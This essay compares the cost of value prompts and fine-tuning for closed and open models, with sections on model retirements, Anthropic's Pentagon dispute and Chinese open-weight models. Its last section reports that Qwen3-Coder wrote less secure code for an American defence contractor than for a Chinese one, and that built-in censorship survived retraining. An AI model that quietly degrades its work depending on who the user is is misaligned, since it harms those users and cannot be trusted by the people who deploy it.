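Suppose a developer steers GPT-6.2 Sol, a closed model, with a 2,000-token values prompt, and each call also has a 500-token question and a 300-token answer. The model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the question and answer cost $0.004. The values prompt adds another $0.004, doubling the cost of each call.

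Prompt caching removes most of that extra cost. The provider stores its processing of text that opens many requests and charges less when that text is sent again. Cached input on Sol costs $0.10 per million tokens, so e falls from $0.004 to $0.0002. Storing the prompt for 30 minutes costs $0.005, slightly more than sending it once without caching, so caching saves money from the second call within the 30 minutes. The figures below leave out the cost of renewing the stored prompt all day, which is about $0.24.

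For the open model, suppose a rented server costs $3 an hour, or $72 a day, and can handle two calls a second. The developer pays for the server even when it is idle, so each call costs $0.0072 at 10,000 calls a day and $0.00072 at 100,000.

Computation is a small part of F. Training GPT-4.1 Mini on 2,000 examples of 800 tokens for three passes would cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $5 per million tokens. People's time costs far more. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands of examples. At $15 each, 1,000 examples cost $15,000, and $5,000 for testing brings F to about $20,000. If the first version fails its tests and the developer has to repeat the work, k is 2 and the total is $40,000.

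| Closed model | Cost per 1,000 calls, prompt cached | Cost per 1,000 calls, not cached | Fine-tuning pays after, at 10,000 calls a day | Fine-tuning pays after, at 100,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.22 | $0.40 | Never | Never |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $4.20 | $8.00 | Never | 11.5 million calls (115 days) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $16.80 | $32.00 | 4.2 million calls (417 days) | 2.5 million calls (25 days) |

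The last two columns assume that the prompt is cached.

### Which assumptions change the answer

Apart from traffic, the choice of closed model affects the comparison most, because Astra costs 76 times as much per call as Luna. The comparison is only fair if the tuned open model gives equally good answers, so a developer should first find the cheapest closed model that does the job with a good prompt. If Luna is good enough, fine-tuning cannot be cheaper in this example at any volume the server could handle. Even at its full capacity of 172,800 calls a day, the server would cost about $0.42 per 1,000 calls, nearly twice as much as Luna.

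Idle hardware matters almost as much. The server needs about 17,000 calls a day to match Sol's cost per call, and more than that to start recovering the $40,000. Fine-tuning through a provider may not avoid the cost of idle hardware. Microsoft charges by the hour to host a tuned model, with or without traffic, and removes the deployment after 15 days without use, although the customer can redeploy it.

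A host can remove some of the idle time by running many customers' LoRA files on one shared base model, and charge each customer only for use. If that lowers o to $0.0005, fine-tuning would become cheaper overall than Sol after about 10.8 million calls, which would take almost three years at 10,000 calls a day. A small company would probably replace its base model before then.

Without caching, fine-tuning at 100,000 calls a day would break even with Sol after 55 days instead of 115. Microsoft lists shorter prompts among the savings from fine-tuning, but caching shrinks that saving by making repeated instructions cheaper. The saving also depends on training without the long prompt, because Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message after training as during it.

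Other kinds of steering cost much more than a prompt. If the developer draws eight answers from Sol and keeps the best, c + e rises to about $34 per 1,000 calls, not counting the cost of scoring them. Fine-tuning would then pay for itself after about 150 days, even at only 10,000 calls a day. Reasoning also raises the cost, because providers charge for the working text as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning per call add $10 per 1,000 calls on Sol, more than twice the original bill. On Luna they add only $0.50, which brings its cost to $0.72, the same as the open model's at 100,000 calls a day. If the open model also has to reason to perform as well, its server will handle fewer calls, and it will lose some of its cost advantage.

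Falling prices also make fine-tuning less worthwhile, because the developer pays F upfront and recovers it gradually. If OpenAI halves the price of Sol on day 60, a developer making 100,000 calls a day will have recovered about $20,900 of the $40,000, but each later call will save less than half as much as before. Fine-tuning then breaks even after 199 days instead of 115. A cut of that size is realistic, since GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 for input and $5 for output per million tokens, compared with $2 and $12 for GPT-5.6 Terra after OpenAI lowered its price in July.

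The formula also treats every answer as equally good, and a small difference in compliance can outweigh all the prices. Let b be the cost of an answer that breaks one of the company's values, and d the closed system's failure rate minus the open one's. The break-even point becomes:

N* = kF / (c + e − o + bd)

If an employee has to correct each bad answer at a cost of $1, and the tuned model fails 2 percentage points less often, then bd is $20 per 1,000 calls, nearly five times the total cost of using Sol. At 10,000 calls a day, fine-tuning would then recover its cost within about eight months, whereas without that saving it never would. If the tuned model failed 2 points more often, no realistic saving on computation would cover the cost of the extra failures. Differences of two or three points in the workplace-values experiment were too small to rely on, so a company whose failures are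 costly should spend more on measuring the difference in failure rates, d, than on negotiating c.

### Retired models mean testing again

In the formula, k is the number of times the developer pays for fine-tuning. With a closed model, k increases whenever the provider retires the base model and the developer fine-tunes a newer one, if one is available to train. A developer who downloads an open model can keep the same weights indefinitely and retrain only when a new base model is worth the effort.

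Customers who only prompt also have work to do when a model is shut down, because a prompt written for one model may do worse on the next, as Lesort and colleagues found with chess puzzles. OpenAI recommends running typical requests on both the old and the new model and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. A company with a values prompt would therefore repeat its compliance tests, including the long conversations.

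If m retirements occur during the period and each costs R for retesting and rewording, the break-even point becomes:

N* = (kF − mR) / (c + e − o)

With one retirement and R at $5,000, fine-tuning becomes cheaper than using Sol after about 10.1 million calls instead of 11.5 million. Retesting strengthens the case for fine-tuning only modestly because changing a prompt usually takes much less work than collecting a new set of training examples.

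Retirements seem to be coming faster. The dates in OpenAI's model names and its shutdown schedule give these lifetimes:

| Model version | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 6, 2024) | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 (April 14, 2025) | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (March 17, 2026) | April 1, 2027 | 12 months |

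Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the last is small and cheap. But a developer starting now would be wise to plan for at least one change of model a year.

Other providers besides OpenAI are also retiring models. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reports that Microsoft's service will drop 29 models in eight weeks, and Microsoft names a replacement for only nine of them.

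GPT-6 Luna, a recommended replacement, reasons by default, unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Digital Matters warns that this can raise costs, slow down answers and break older software that relies on the model to call functions. A developer can turn reasoning off but should then test the model with it off, since compliance may differ between the two settings.

The tests can also depend on the provider. OpenAI's platform for running evaluations and its service for storing reusable prompts were due to close on November 30, 2026. Developers who used them had to move their tests and prompts elsewhere, just before many needed both to check a new model. Developers can keep the test questions, the judge's instructions and the past scores on their own computers, which costs almost nothing and makes the next change easier.

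### A provider's limits on use

A provider can also restrict what customers do with a model that is still available, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

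The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that argument, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Any customer of a closed model has reason to share this concern, because the provider can train new values into the next version, block requests or withdraw the model, and the customer cannot inspect the weights to see what has changed. An army relying on the model during an operation would have more to lose than a travel company.

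A federal court in California also sided with Anthropic in August, finding that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic had asked for limits on two uses that many people would consider dangerous. If a government can punish a supplier for asking, other providers may hesitate to set their own limits. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

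The two courts answered different questions. A customer can be dangerously dependent on a provider even if the government's motive for punishing that provider was unlawful. The appeals court's reasoning also does not depend on whether Anthropic's two limits were good, because a provider that accepted every military use could still alter its model.

A system prompt could not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed over which uses to permit. With open weights, the Pentagon could run a fixed copy that its maker could not change or switch off. It would still have to test for whatever values the maker had trained in, and it would lose the provider's monitoring, which is one of the few checks on how people use a closed model. Whether losing that monitoring is good or bad depends on whether one trusts the Pentagon or the provider more to decide how the model is used.

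### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

Many American companies that want to escape these limits and costs have turned to Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the practice, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that both startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind Cursor.

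The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

Some of the evidence from retrained Chinese models supports their concern. The censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1 partly survived Perplexity's retraining. In Hirundo's test on one programming task, Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Bakman and colleagues also proved that testing a model's answers cannot show whether it will stay safe after further training, which matters to a federal agency that plans to fine-tune a model from a supplier it distrusts.

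The companies also have a reasonable case. A model running on an American company's own servers doesn't send customers' data to China just because a Chinese company trained it. The company can test the weights, retrain them and keep a version that works, which it can't do with a rented model. Even companies that never use Chinese models may benefit from them. Axios reports that competition from cheaper Chinese models has put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

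The risk also depends on the task. A slanted answer about Taiwan from a hotel-booking assistant would be embarrassing but do little damage, while a hidden flaw in a power company's login system could be very serious. The chairs' proposal to restrict the models in federal work and sensitive infrastructure is narrower than a general ban and fits that difference in risk fairly well.

Their warning that removal would take years seems right for some companies and too pessimistic for others. A developer who has trained a small LoRA on 1,000 examples can reuse the examples and tests with another base model, so switching might take weeks. According to Voss, Cursor's maker keeps training its models on feedback from its product, and a company like that would have much more to rebuild. There are open-weight alternatives, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, both of which Microsoft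 would fine-tune for customers in May, though it would also fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen 32B.

If Congress adopted the proposal, a federal contractor with a tuned Qwen model would have to pay to train and test at least once more, on a different base model, even though the old weights still worked. A developer who expects to bid for federal contracts should add that cost to kF before choosing the cheapest model to download.
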